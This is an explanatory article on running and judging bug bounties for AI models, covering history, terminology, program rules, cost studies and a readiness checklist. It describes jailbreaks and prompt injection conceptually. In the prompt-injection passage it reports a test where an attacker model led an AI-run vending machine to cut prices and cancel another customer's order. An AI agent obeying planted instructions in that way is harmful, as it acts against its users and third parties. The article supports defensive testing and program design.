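# Bug bounties for AI safety and security: how to run one, how to judge one, and whether they can become an industry standard

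## How software bug bounties work and how AI companies adopted them

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, mostly for security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker read, change or break something they should not have access to. The company pays these outsiders, usually called researchers or bounty hunters, only for findings it accepts, not for the hours they spend searching. Far more people examine its product than it could employ, but it has to read every report they submit.

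Since 2023, the large AI developers have also run bug bounties, at first for ordinary security flaws in their websites and apps, and later for failures of the models themselves. They copied most of the process from software bounties, so a simple software example is the easiest way to understand it.

### From discovery to payment

Suppose a researcher notices that a web service's billing page lets one customer see another's invoice. The company's published rules determine what the researcher may do next. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set such rules on May 7, 2026 for the bounty on its own infrastructure and code.

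Rules of this kind set the scope, meaning which products and kinds of flaw a program accepts reports about. Anthropic excludes physical break-ins, phishing of its staff and attacks that merely overload a server, among other things. The rules also limit how people may test. Researchers must not compromise anyone else's account, so the finder of the invoice flaw would open two accounts and show that the first can read the second's invoice. They must do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, keep no data, and report any data they came across by accident. In return they get a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test within the rules. Anthropic's version covers legal action, and Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

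When a researcher submits a report, Anthropic wants it to cover one flaw (unless several have to work together to do damage), give steps that another person can repeat, and include a working demonstration. It may close reports that came from an automated scanner or an AI model and turn out to be false or merely theoretical.

The next stage is triage, in which staff check, reproduce, rank and route incoming reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its staff then follow the researcher's steps to see whether they get the same result, and check whether someone else has already reported the flaw. Anthropic pays only for the first report it can fully reproduce, and pays once when several flaws share a cause, so a researcher can do sound work and earn nothing. At Google, about one in six of the more than 140 reports on generative AI products in the first year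 led a product team to change something, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Google's staff described that rate as similar to the one across its bounties generally.

A valid report gets a severity rating, which ranks how serious the flaw is. The rating for the invoice flaw would depend partly on whether an attacker could page through every customer's invoices or only stumble on one. Microsoft publishes its criteria in tables called "bug bars", and its *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) points researchers to two of them, one for online services and one for AI. The rating usually determines how fast engineers must act and how much the finder earns. Some companies pay once they have confirmed the flaw, while others wait until they have fixed it.

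Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Anthropic asks researchers to tell nobody until they have its written confirmation, and offers to credit them by name. Google pays only researchers who give it reasonable notice before publishing, but it claims no control over what they eventually publish.

At nearly every one of these steps, the company is judging a report about its own product. It decides whether the report reproduces, who was first, how bad the flaw is, and whether the researcher followed the rules. Researchers accept this partly because the facts are usually checkable. Anyone who follows the report's instructions either sees the invoice or doesn't. Reports about language models are harder to check because the same input can produce different answers on different tries. When Google's staff fail to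 reproduce a report about a model, they cannot tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the behavior appears only once in a hundred attempts.

### Disclosure programs, bounties and platforms

A vulnerability disclosure program is a channel and policy for receiving flaw reports, with no promise of payment. Everything in the invoice story could happen under such a program, except the reward and the rules for dividing it. Anthropic ran one alongside its bounty until May 7, 2026, when it closed the program to new reports and sent researchers to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

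The two sets of rules are nearly identical on how people may test, the three-day acknowledgement and safe harbor. The bounty mostly adds rules about payment: who gets paid when two people find the same thing, how many rewards a single underlying cause can earn, and what a report is worth if it only leads to a change in the documentation. These questions matter little when nobody gets paid, but they can become the main source of disputes once money is involved. This drawback of bounties is easy to overlook from outside.

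The case for paying bounties is that people who find serious flaws can sell them elsewhere. Brokers, spyware firms and governments buy undisclosed vulnerabilities, sometimes for more than a million dollars. Most bounties don't try to match those prices, but they offer researchers a legal way to sell what they find, some public credit and a reason to look for flaws in the first place.

Many companies run their bounties with help from platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. These businesses host the client's rules, receive reports, maintain researchers' accounts and track records, and pay out rewards in amounts the client sets. They also make private programs easy to run, because the client can invite researchers from an existing pool. OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, had Bugcrowd manage submissions and rewards for its first bounty. Anthropic uses HackerOne. Google and Microsoft take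 reports through their own portals.

A company can run its bounty on a platform and still judge the reports itself. OpenAI's newer safety bounty runs on Bugcrowd, as its earlier bounty does, but OpenAI's own safety and security teams triage the reports and may move them between the two programs (OpenAI, 2026).

### From Netscape to the Pentagon

Bug bounties are older than the web. In 1983, the software firm Hunter & Ready advertised a Volkswagen Beetle as the prize for finding a bug in its operating system. People usually date the modern bug bounty to 1995, when Netscape offered rewards for bugs in the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser.

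For some years after that, third parties did much of the buying. The Zero Day Initiative, started by the security firm TippingPoint in 2005, bought reports of flaws in other companies' products, passed them to those companies, and meanwhile used them to protect TippingPoint's own customers. Such programs put a price on vulnerability reports when many software makers still expected to get them free.

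The large software makers then began buying bug reports themselves. Google's program dates from 2010, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and by 2025 it was paying more than 700 researchers a year. Microsoft followed in 2013. In March 2016 the US Department of Defense announced "Hack the Pentagon", the federal government's first bug bounty, which invited vetted outsiders to attack some of the department's public websites. The military's example made it harder for ordinary companies to argue that inviting hackers was reckless.

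When AI companies began to consider bounties, they could copy an established practice that already had platforms, standard legal wording and thousands of experienced researchers. But they had no agreed definition of a bug in a language model.

### Terms for flaws in AI systems

"Vulnerability" is too narrow a word for much of what goes wrong with AI. It suggests that somebody has broken through a boundary, but a chatbot can give its own user dangerous instructions without any break-in. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore use the broader term "flaw", which they define as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before any harm has happened.

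A made-up example helps distinguish the remaining terms. A company builds a cooking assistant on a language model and decides that the assistant must never help with desserts.

Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, usually with invited or paid testers. The maker might hire three people for a week before launch and tell them to get a dessert recipe out of the assistant any way they can. The main practical difference from a bounty is that these testers are paid even if they fail. Red teaming and bounties can also inform each other. Google (2023) drew on its own red team's exercises when it first listed the AI flaws it would pay for.

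A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. For example, if an assistant is not allowed to give recipes, a wording that gets it to explain how to make pancakes is a jailbreak, and if the same wording also works for cakes, puddings and ice cream, it is a universal one. Companies care far more about universal jailbreaks because someone with a harmful project usually needs answers to many questions, and a jailbreak that works for only one of them doesn't help much.

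A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. The dessert maker could put one in front of the assistant to block any message that looks like a request for something sweet. The classifier would miss some of those requests and block some harmless ones, and a cautious maker would accept that a customer asking how to roast sweet potatoes sometimes gets refused. Anthropic says it makes the same tradeoff with the classifiers on its Fable 5 model, deliberately blocking some harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A jailbreak of such a system has to get past both the classifier and the model's own training.

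A prompt injection is text planted in material an AI system reads to make the system act against its user's wishes. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to summarize a soup recipe on a website whose owner has hidden a line telling AI systems to add ten tins of stock to the reader's shopping basket. The injection works if the assistant adds them. The customer is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak, and bounty rules depend heavily on this difference. Prompt injection has a victim and is much like the invoice flaw, so it fits the rules of traditional software bounties. A jailbreak usually affects only the attacker's own session, which was one of Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its program.

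Finally, capability gain is what a flaw lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. The pancake jailbreak yields no capability gain, even if it embarrasses the maker, because cookbooks already contain pancake recipes. A jailbreak would yield a capability gain if it produced a recipe that no other source could supply.

### How AI companies took up bounties

The main steps, in order:

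- April 11, 2023: OpenAI opened a bounty for security holes in its systems.
- October 2023: Microsoft (2023) announced an AI bounty at BlueHat, its security conference, starting with the AI features of the Bing search engine.
- October 26, 2023: Google extended its existing program to flaws specific to AI, including some prompt injections.
- August 2024: in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company offered invited researchers rewards for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet released.
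- February 2025: Microsoft began to reward flaws of moderate severity in its Copilot consumer products.
- July 2025: OpenAI started its biology bounties with a private campaign on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web.
- August 25, 2025: OpenAI took applications for a second round, under the title OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).
- October 6, 2025: Google gave AI flaws a program of their own, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, presented as a single set of rules and reward tables.
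- March 25, 2026: OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for the misuse of AI agents and for other safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities.
- April 23, 2026: applications opened for a further biology round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).
- July 2026: Anthropic publicized a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities.
- July 9, 2026: OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into an ongoing private program.

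Anthropic was already paying for model failures before its August 2024 program, through a smaller invite-only bounty on its released models, run with HackerOne. The 2024 program was new because it tested defenses that Anthropic could still change before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains that the company invited the same researchers back the next year to test another unreleased system. By March 2026, Anthropic was describing an ongoing program in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

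SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) quotes OpenAI as saying that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program." A little over two years later, OpenAI was paying for jailbreaks, most likely because it had found a way to define the problem so that it does fit. For the GPT-5 round, it fixed a list of ten biology and chemistry questions in advance and offered its top reward for one prompt that gets all ten answered from a fresh chat. Staff can check a submission by running the prompt and counting the answers. This leaves out most of what people mean by model safety, so the 2023 statement may still be right about the rest.

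Politics played some part. Google presented its 2023 extension as a way to carry out the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made at the White House that July. Anthropic cited the same commitments for its 2024 program, along with a code of conduct from the G7 governments. It is hard to know how much these promises influenced the companies, since all of them also had commercial reasons to want the reports.

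Bounties for AI-specific flaws remain small compared with the software programs they grew out of. Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's total payments for AI-related issues at just over $430,000 by October 2025, and the company paid more than $17 million across all its programs that year. By Google's own figures, an invite-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 awarded over $400,000. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, very little of it came from the open call. OpenAI's security bounty, a conventional software program, had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

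The programs in the timeline also differ in whether anyone can report to them or they choose their testers. The public ones mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes them from its Safety Bug Bounty, and Anthropic excludes them from its software bounty but takes reports of them by email, without a reward. The programs that pay for universal jailbreaks in biology require testers to apply and sign non-disclosure agreements. Someone outside these programs who finds such a jailbreak is in effect limited to a disclosure program, where they can report it but receive no reward.

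Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program is harder to classify. It grew out of events that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model. Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and it restored access on July 1, after the government had lifted the controls. In a later account of the model's safeguards, Anthropic invites security researchers in general to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, which is a wider invitation than in any of the biology programs. But it promises no payment there, which makes this a disclosure program run on a bounty platform.

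## Deciding whether a bounty suits the system to be tested

In the early rules of its security bounty, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues do not fit a bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. A company can use the same reasoning to decide which of its systems to put under a bounty and which to test another way.

### Five conditions for a software bounty

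Bounties work for software because most security flaws meet five conditions:

- The flaw is discrete. It is one fault with one cause, so the company can tell who reported it first and pay for it once.
- It is reproducible, so staff who follow the report see what the researcher saw.
- The company that owns the product is able to fix it.
- It is recognizable, in that the company and the researcher would both call it a flaw.
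- The researcher can demonstrate it without hurting anyone.

The table applies these conditions to the invoice flaw, a prompt injection in an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions), and a universal jailbreak.

| Flaw | Discrete? | Reproducible? | Fixable by its owner? | Recognizable? | Safe to demonstrate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web access-control bug: one customer can open another's invoice | Yes, one missing check | Yes, every time | Yes, engineers add the check | Yes, the invoice belongs to someone else | Yes, with two test accounts |
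| Prompt injection: planted text makes an agent cancel a stranger's order | Mostly, though many wordings may work | Yes, as a success rate | Partly in the model, often fully in the software around it | Yes, the customer never asked for it | Yes, with test accounts or a simulation |
| Universal jailbreak: one prompt gets a whole list of forbidden questions answered | Often unclear | Yes, as a success rate | Partly, since variants may still work | Only with expert judgment or a list fixed in advance | No, the proof is the dangerous answer |

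The canceled order comes from a real test. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and used it against an AI-run vending machine in its office. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-Red got the machine to cut one product's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

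As with the invoice flaw, anyone can see from the records what happened, and part of the repair could be the same. Ordinary software can block any cancellation that doesn't come from the customer who placed the order, whatever the model does.

The weakness inside the model is harder to remove. An early version of GPT-Red found one kind of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI trained later models against GPT-Red's attacks, and the same kind works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the invoice flaw would not count as fixed if a few percent of requests still returned a stranger's invoice.

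A universal jailbreak raises the same difficulty, plus some that prompt injection mostly avoids. If two researchers send in differently worded jailbreaks, the company often can't tell whether it has one weakness or two. An engineer can find the line of code where the invoice check is missing, but usually can't trace a jailbreak to one place in a model, whose behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training. This makes it hard to fairly apply the usual rule that the first person to report a fault gets the whole reward.

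It can also be hard to tell whether a jailbreak gives an attacker more capability, because only a specialist can judge whether an answer about a dangerous pathogen is right and how much it would help. OpenAI avoided some of this difficulty in its biology rounds by choosing the questions in advance. Its public safety bounty keeps the conditions of a software bounty. The rules exclude general bypasses of its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, and OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy.

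The most serious problem is demonstrating a flaw safely. A researcher who proves that a biology jailbreak works now has a dangerous answer and a way to get more. The company can reduce the risk by vetting its testers, but it then gives up much of the open access that lets a bounty draw on so many people.

Researchers have not settled whether AI flaws need their own rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) sets out two positions. One is that AI flaws may be special because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data, which older security thinking did not have to consider. The other is that they may be ordinary because a company can describe them by their familiar results, such as an attacker running code on its servers. Each position seems right about some flaws, since most prompt injections look ordinary when judged by their results but biology jailbreaks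 do not.

A company may still have reason to pay for a report when no discrete fix exists. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that AI developers could use reports to improve the safeguards on future models, or to decide to halt a model's deployment for a while. Unlike the invoice report, which leads to a repair, the jailbreak report mostly gives the company a warning about how strong the safeguards are. That warning is worth most before release, when the company can still change the system or delay it, and very little if the company would release the model regardless.

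### What bounties cost in Chrome and Firefox

For flaws that meet the conditions, the evidence that bounties are cheap comes mainly from web browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for flaws in Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190. The rewarded flaws made up 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories over the period and 24% of those in Firefox's.

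SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that the three researchers judged whether this was good value by comparing the programs with the cost of hiring staff. Chrome's program cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one developer on a browser security team cost about $500, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50% in overheads. For that money, Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in versions of Chrome that the public was using, while its most prolific in-house researcher had found 263.

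By that comparison, the Chrome bounty found about 1.4 times as many flaws as one excellent employee, for roughly the same money. The study became known for the much bolder claim that bounties are 2 to 100 times more cost-effective than hiring, as reported in Help Net Security's *Bug bounties are cheaper than hiring full-time bug hunters*. The higher multiples presumably come from comparing the bounty with employees who find far fewer flaws than Google's best.

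The study's daily cost figures also cover only the rewards. They leave out the time staff at Google and Mozilla spent reading every report, including the worthless ones. That time may be considerable. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who had access to Google's internal data, note in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that most reports to the company's programs lead to no product bug.

Finifter and colleagues also cautioned that the balance might differ for other kinds of software. They expected bounties to work better for well-known products, which attract more researchers, and to be less useful to a company that would lose little from a security incident. The makers of popular chatbots meet both conditions, since their products are well known and they would lose a great deal from an incident. A startup selling a specialized model to a dozen hospitals might lose just as heavily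 but attract hardly any researchers.

Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, later asked the same question about programs on HackerOne, using data from December 2018 and January 2019. The average program cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, and the expected yield was 156 valid reports a year, about 13 of them critical. The daily average is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from $126 to $334), and a few large programs cost more than ten times the average.

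Walshe and Simpson put the first-year cost of a London software engineer at about $65,000, including recruitment, so the average bounty cost more than one engineer and less than two. It cost only a little over half as much as the browser security developer in the earlier study, who cost $150,000 a year, so the result depends heavily on which employee is used for comparison. Walshe and Simpson acknowledge that the comparison is of limited use without knowing how many flaws an engineer would find, which neither study measured for a typical employee.

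Another way to value a report is to ask who else would have found the flaw. The company gains little if its staff would have found it a week later, and the fix protects nobody if no attacker would ever have found it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined this question for the same two browsers with far more data: 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders had filed 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

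The flaws that staff and outsiders reported differed significantly in severity, in the type of programming error and in the part of the browser affected. This supports bounties better than the cost comparison does, because another employee, even at the same price, would probably not have found the same flaws as the outsiders. It is also a reason to keep employees looking for flaws alongside a bounty.

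The match with real attackers was weaker, and bounty hunters spent some of their effort in areas attackers weren't targeting. The comparison is rough because Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected a version in general use, compared with 79% of the flaws outsiders reported, and the exploited flaws were more often severe.

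Neither cost study counts the attacks that a bounty prevents by giving hackers a better option than attacking. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical analysis, models this effect and finds that a bounty can benefit a company even when the hackers are inefficient at finding flaws. In the same model, having more participants can make the bounty less attractive to the company.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable calculation for AI models, and a count of flaws would mean less for them. When Google fixes 500 separate browser flaws, attackers have 500 fewer ways in, but 500 jailbreaks might all exploit the same handful of weaknesses. A company that blocked the wording of each jailbreak could end up with a model about as easy to break as before.

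### Other ways to pay for testing

A company considering a bounty also has to compare it with other uses of the same money, such as building an internal red team, hiring outside testers on contract, commissioning an audit, or sponsoring a contest with prizes. These options differ mainly in who chooses what to attack, whether testers are paid if they find nothing, and how much of the system gets examined.

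| Form of testing | Who chooses the target | Who is paid when nothing is found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The company sets the scope, and each researcher picks a spot within it | No outside researcher | Potentially very wide, but uneven and largely unrecorded |
| Internal red team | The company | The staff, through their salaries | Deep, within the time and habits of a small group |
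| Contracted testers | The company, in the contract | The testers | Agreed parts of the system for an agreed period |
| Audit | Whoever sets the criteria: the company, a customer or sometimes the law | The auditor | Everything on the list of criteria and little beyond it |
| Prize contest | The organizer and its sponsors | No contestant | Many attempts at a few prepared scenarios |

The company pays for a bounty mostly when someone finds a problem, which is an advantage but also the bounty's main weakness. Contracted testers who find nothing can at least list what they tried, but when a bounty brings in nothing, the company doesn't know whether hundreds of people failed or nobody looked.

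The crowd can also be smaller than it seems. On HackerOne, Walshe and Simpson found that the top 100 users submitted 40,690 of almost 72,000 vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers over two years of Google's main bounty and its cloud program, or about two each. A company can't plan around people who contribute this irregularly, so it shouldn't make a bounty the only test of anything important.

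Internal red teaming for prompt injection has recently become much stronger. Help Net Security reports that in a recreation of an earlier prompt injection test, the red-teaming tool GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red teamers succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI produced these results itself, on a model it has since replaced. But if these results hold up, a company with a similar tool can find most common injections before outsiders do, and a bounty would mainly be worth paying for whatever the tool misses.

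GPT-Red will probably miss some flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on just 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but this is partly because OpenAI trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks. People who have never seen GPT-Red's methods are therefore a useful check on it. The browser data also suggest this, since outsiders found different flaws from the staff.

Contests can provide that outside view without exposing a live product. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for the large AI developers, runs them on its Arena platform, which it relaunched on October 20, 2026. The opening event is a prompt injection challenge with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That is a large sum for an AI bounty, more than two-thirds of what Google had paid for AI flaws by October 2025.

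Gray Swan builds the contest targets itself. Contestants attack agents inside simulated environments, and new scenarios appear each week until November 2. Gray Swan and outside testers first check whether anything can escape from a simulation, and Gray Swan then monitors what the agents do during the contest. A person must stay in control of each agent under test, and contestants who ignore an agent's misbehavior are barred from this contest and future ones.

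This arrangement lets the organizer decide beforehand what counts as success and ensures that a successful attack harms no real customer, neither of which is guaranteed in a bounty on an AI system. But it is less realistic, because a flaw in a simulated shop may not exist in the sponsor's own product, and the product may have flaws that no scenario includes. The contest also ends, whereas a bounty can stay open through every update to the model.

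Arena contestants, like researchers in a bounty, go unpaid when their attempts fail. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer at a games company who started jailbreaking models for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year, or at most $10 per challenge. Finifter and colleagues likewise found that most people rewarded by the browser programs had received only one reward, and that the work rarely paid as well as a job.

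It's uncertain how long so many people will keep doing this. About 15,000 joined the Arena's community after it first opened in September 2024. At that time, contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to do it has shrunk. The new Arena includes beginner challenges and training certificates, partly to rebuild that pool. A company planning an open bounty on its agents would recruit from the same pool.

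For universal jailbreaks, the closest match is a service that Gray Swan sells separately. It runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes test models without their safeguards. OpenAI's biology bounties impose similar conditions. Once a company has restricted who may test, decided what they will attack and bound them to secrecy, the main feature of a bounty that remains is payment only for success. For dangerous material, it may be better to pay testers for their time as well, because the company needs to know how hard they tried even if they all fail.

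### Whether the company can use the reports

Katie Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's bounty and Hack the Pentagon and now runs the consultancy Luta Security, argues that many companies start bounties before they can fix the bugs reported to them. At the Black Hat security conference in 2022, she called this "bug bounty Botox". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounty Botox*, she described companies that launch a program for show, may pay for bugs without fixing them, and use the platform's non-disclosure terms to keep them secret.

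Paying for a flaw report without fixing the flaw can do harm as well as waste money. The person who reported the flaw knows about it, and somebody else may find it independently. In Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, Moussouris points out that a company that pays only the first finder, in return for silence, gives later finders a reason to publish, because they have no reward to lose and haven't signed anything.

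She also thinks companies underestimate the alternatives. In O'Reilly's *Katie Moussouris on procuring and processing bug reports*, she asks how much a company would save by finding the same bugs through a decent testing program and perhaps one full-time employee before paying a provider to sift through reports. *Uncover the vulnerability and exploit internally, don’t rely on bug bounties alone* (Chng, 2019) reports her view that bounties should be used to find the well-hidden flaws that in-house experts cannot.

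Moussouris argues from her experience as a consultant, and her firm advises companies on these problems, so we can't tell from her account how common unfixed bugs are. Her reasoning still holds, and it also applies to a problem in AI that she didn't cover. A small software company may be unable to fix the invoice flaw because it has no spare engineers, whereas a large AI developer has plenty of engineers but may not know of a complete fix for some jailbreaks. The developer therefore has to judge its readiness separately for each kind of flaw it plans to pay for.

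Kimber Dowsett, who worked on the disclosure policy at 18F, a US government digital services office, recommends starting small. 18F's policy first covered three websites. Before adding another, staff reviewed the site's code and the results of its penetration tests, in which testers attack an agreed target. In O'Reilly's *Kimber Dowsett on developing and maturing a vulnerability disclosure program*, she also warns that an organization ready to receive reports may well not be ready to pay for them.

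Their advice and the five conditions for a software bounty lead to a checklist. A company should be able to answer yes to each of these questions before it offers money:

1. Has it already tested the system itself and fixed what it found? If its staff still find flaws easily, it would be paying outsiders for the same ones.
2. Does it already handle unpaid reports well? A disclosure program shows how many reports arrive and how much work they make before rewards bring in more. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 36% of AI vendors had no channel for reports at all.
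3. Does every kind of flaw in scope have a team with the skill and the time to deal with it? Security engineers can add a missing access check, but they may need the people who train the model to deal with a prompt injection.
4. Does it know how long its repairs take at each level of severity, and how often it has to reopen a case? Moussouris recommends both measures. She also suggests counting duplicate reports, since a flaw that many people report is probably easy to find.
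5. Can it write down what counts as a valid finding, so that two members of staff would reach the same decision? For an agent this might be a list of actions it must never take, and for a jailbreak a fixed set of questions.
6. Can a researcher prove the flaw without harming anyone or producing dangerous material? If test accounts or a simulation won't make that possible, the company should use vetted testers under contract.
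7. Has someone decided what the company will do about a flaw it can't fully fix? It might switch off a feature, restrict who can use it or delay a release, but it should know who has the authority to order that.
8. Is the first scope small enough that the company could cope with several serious reports in one week? It can add products later, once it has seen how long the first reports take to resolve.

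## Defining which flaws earn a reward

Defining a valid finding is much harder for an AI model than for a website. In a 2024 Microsoft podcast, the company's Andrew Paverd calls a clear definition of a bug the "critical first ingredient" of any bounty. Researchers and staff need shared terms for what a flaw is, what it affects and how severe it is. In their public programs, the large AI developers have mostly met this need by paying only for flaws that resemble software bugs.

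### What the main programs pay for

The table below compares five programs. The Microsoft row is based on Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, and the Google row is based on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, from October 2025. The row on OpenAI's security bounty uses that program's earlier rules. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports higher rewards since November 2026, but no change in the kinds of flaw OpenAI accepts.

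| Program | What it pays for | What it excludes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (public) | Security holes in OpenAI's systems | Jailbreaks and harmful or false answers, unless they have a verifiable effect on security | Model safety issues are not discrete bugs that can be directly fixed |
| OpenAI safety bounty (public) | Prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks, and other bypasses of content rules with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse | The program rewards bug fixes, not general improvements |
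| Anthropic model safety program (by application) | New universal jailbreaks that draw detailed answers to a set of biological questions | Narrow jailbreaks, and ordinary security holes, which have their own program | Jailbreaks could have worse consequences as models become more capable |
| Google's AI program, as described by SecurityWeek (public) | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters or cause a lasting outage | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, and prompt injections as such | A bounty is the wrong format for problems with content |
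| Microsoft Copilot bounty (public) | Security flaws of at least moderate severity, including some that manipulate a model's output | Prompt injections that affect only the attacker, content problems, leaked system prompts, flaws in OpenAI's models | The program is for technical flaws that directly affect customers' security |

Outside its bounties, OpenAI also separates model failures from security flaws. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) from its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers that security staff use for individual flaws.

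Google and Microsoft decide which flaws earn a reward largely by whether the flaw harms someone other than the tester. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among Google's exclusions, yet Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data, and a prompt injection can do either. Google most likely bases rewards on what an attack does, regardless of the method. Its earlier rules (Google, 2023) worked that way, accepting prompt injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts or assets.

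The companies agree less about what counts as a secret. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for leaked system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Google's 2023 rules covered them only if they contained sensitive information, and Anthropic publishes its own. OpenAI's safety bounty, however, pays researchers who get a model to reveal proprietary information related to its reasoning.

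Some flaws qualify for neither of the two programs that might cover them. Microsoft builds Copilot partly on OpenAI's models and asks researchers to report flaws in those models to OpenAI, but both of OpenAI's public bounties exclude jailbreaks. A researcher who jailbreaks Copilot through a weakness in an OpenAI model would therefore probably earn nothing from either company, however serious the weakness, unless a private program covered it.

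A reward can also depend on when a flaw is reported and who reports it. From February 17 to March 18, 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for its office software, and only participants in one of its live hacking events could earn rewards. That program paid only for flaws rated at least "important", while the consumer Copilot program also pays for "moderate" ones.

### Why private programs buy jailbreaks that public ones refuse

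Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they have no victim, because duplicates are hard to identify, and because a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case nobody could remove them all.

An open offer could therefore commit a company to paying for an unlimited number of reports, many of them trivial. OpenAI won't pay for some jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. Google likewise excluded anything harmful that people could already do with other tools, such as getting the answer to a dangerous question when it's already online.

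A private program for universal jailbreaks avoids most of these problems. The company doesn't need to check whether the researcher's session harmed anyone, because it has decided beforehand that the answers themselves are dangerous. It can limit its costs by paying only for new jailbreaks, as Anthropic does, or only for the first success, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Since few jailbreaks work on a whole list of questions, its staff should have fewer valid reports to compare.

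Google's point about an infinite supply still applies, but it matters less to a company that runs a bounty mainly to measure its defenses. Anthropic says it wants to continuously assess how well its safeguards work and to test whether its monitoring detects attacks. It also says it wants to give people a reason to report jailbreaks already circulating in public. It is unclear how that fits with rewarding novel jailbreaks, since one taken from a public forum is not new.

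### Turning an aim into a win condition

Suppose OpenAI had asked researchers to show that GPT-5 could help somebody build a biological weapon. Almost any submission would have started an argument about how much the model had helped, and whether a library would have done as well. OpenAI replaced that aim with its ten biology and chemistry questions, which one prompt had to get answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Each part of that condition prevents a dispute:

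- Fixed questions mean that nobody has to argue afterwards about whether a topic is dangerous enough.
- The single prompt tests whether the jailbreak is universal. A researcher who writes a separate prompt for every question has found ten narrow jailbreaks, for which OpenAI offered a smaller prize.
- A clean chat has no earlier conversation in it, so OpenAI's staff can start from the same place as the researcher.
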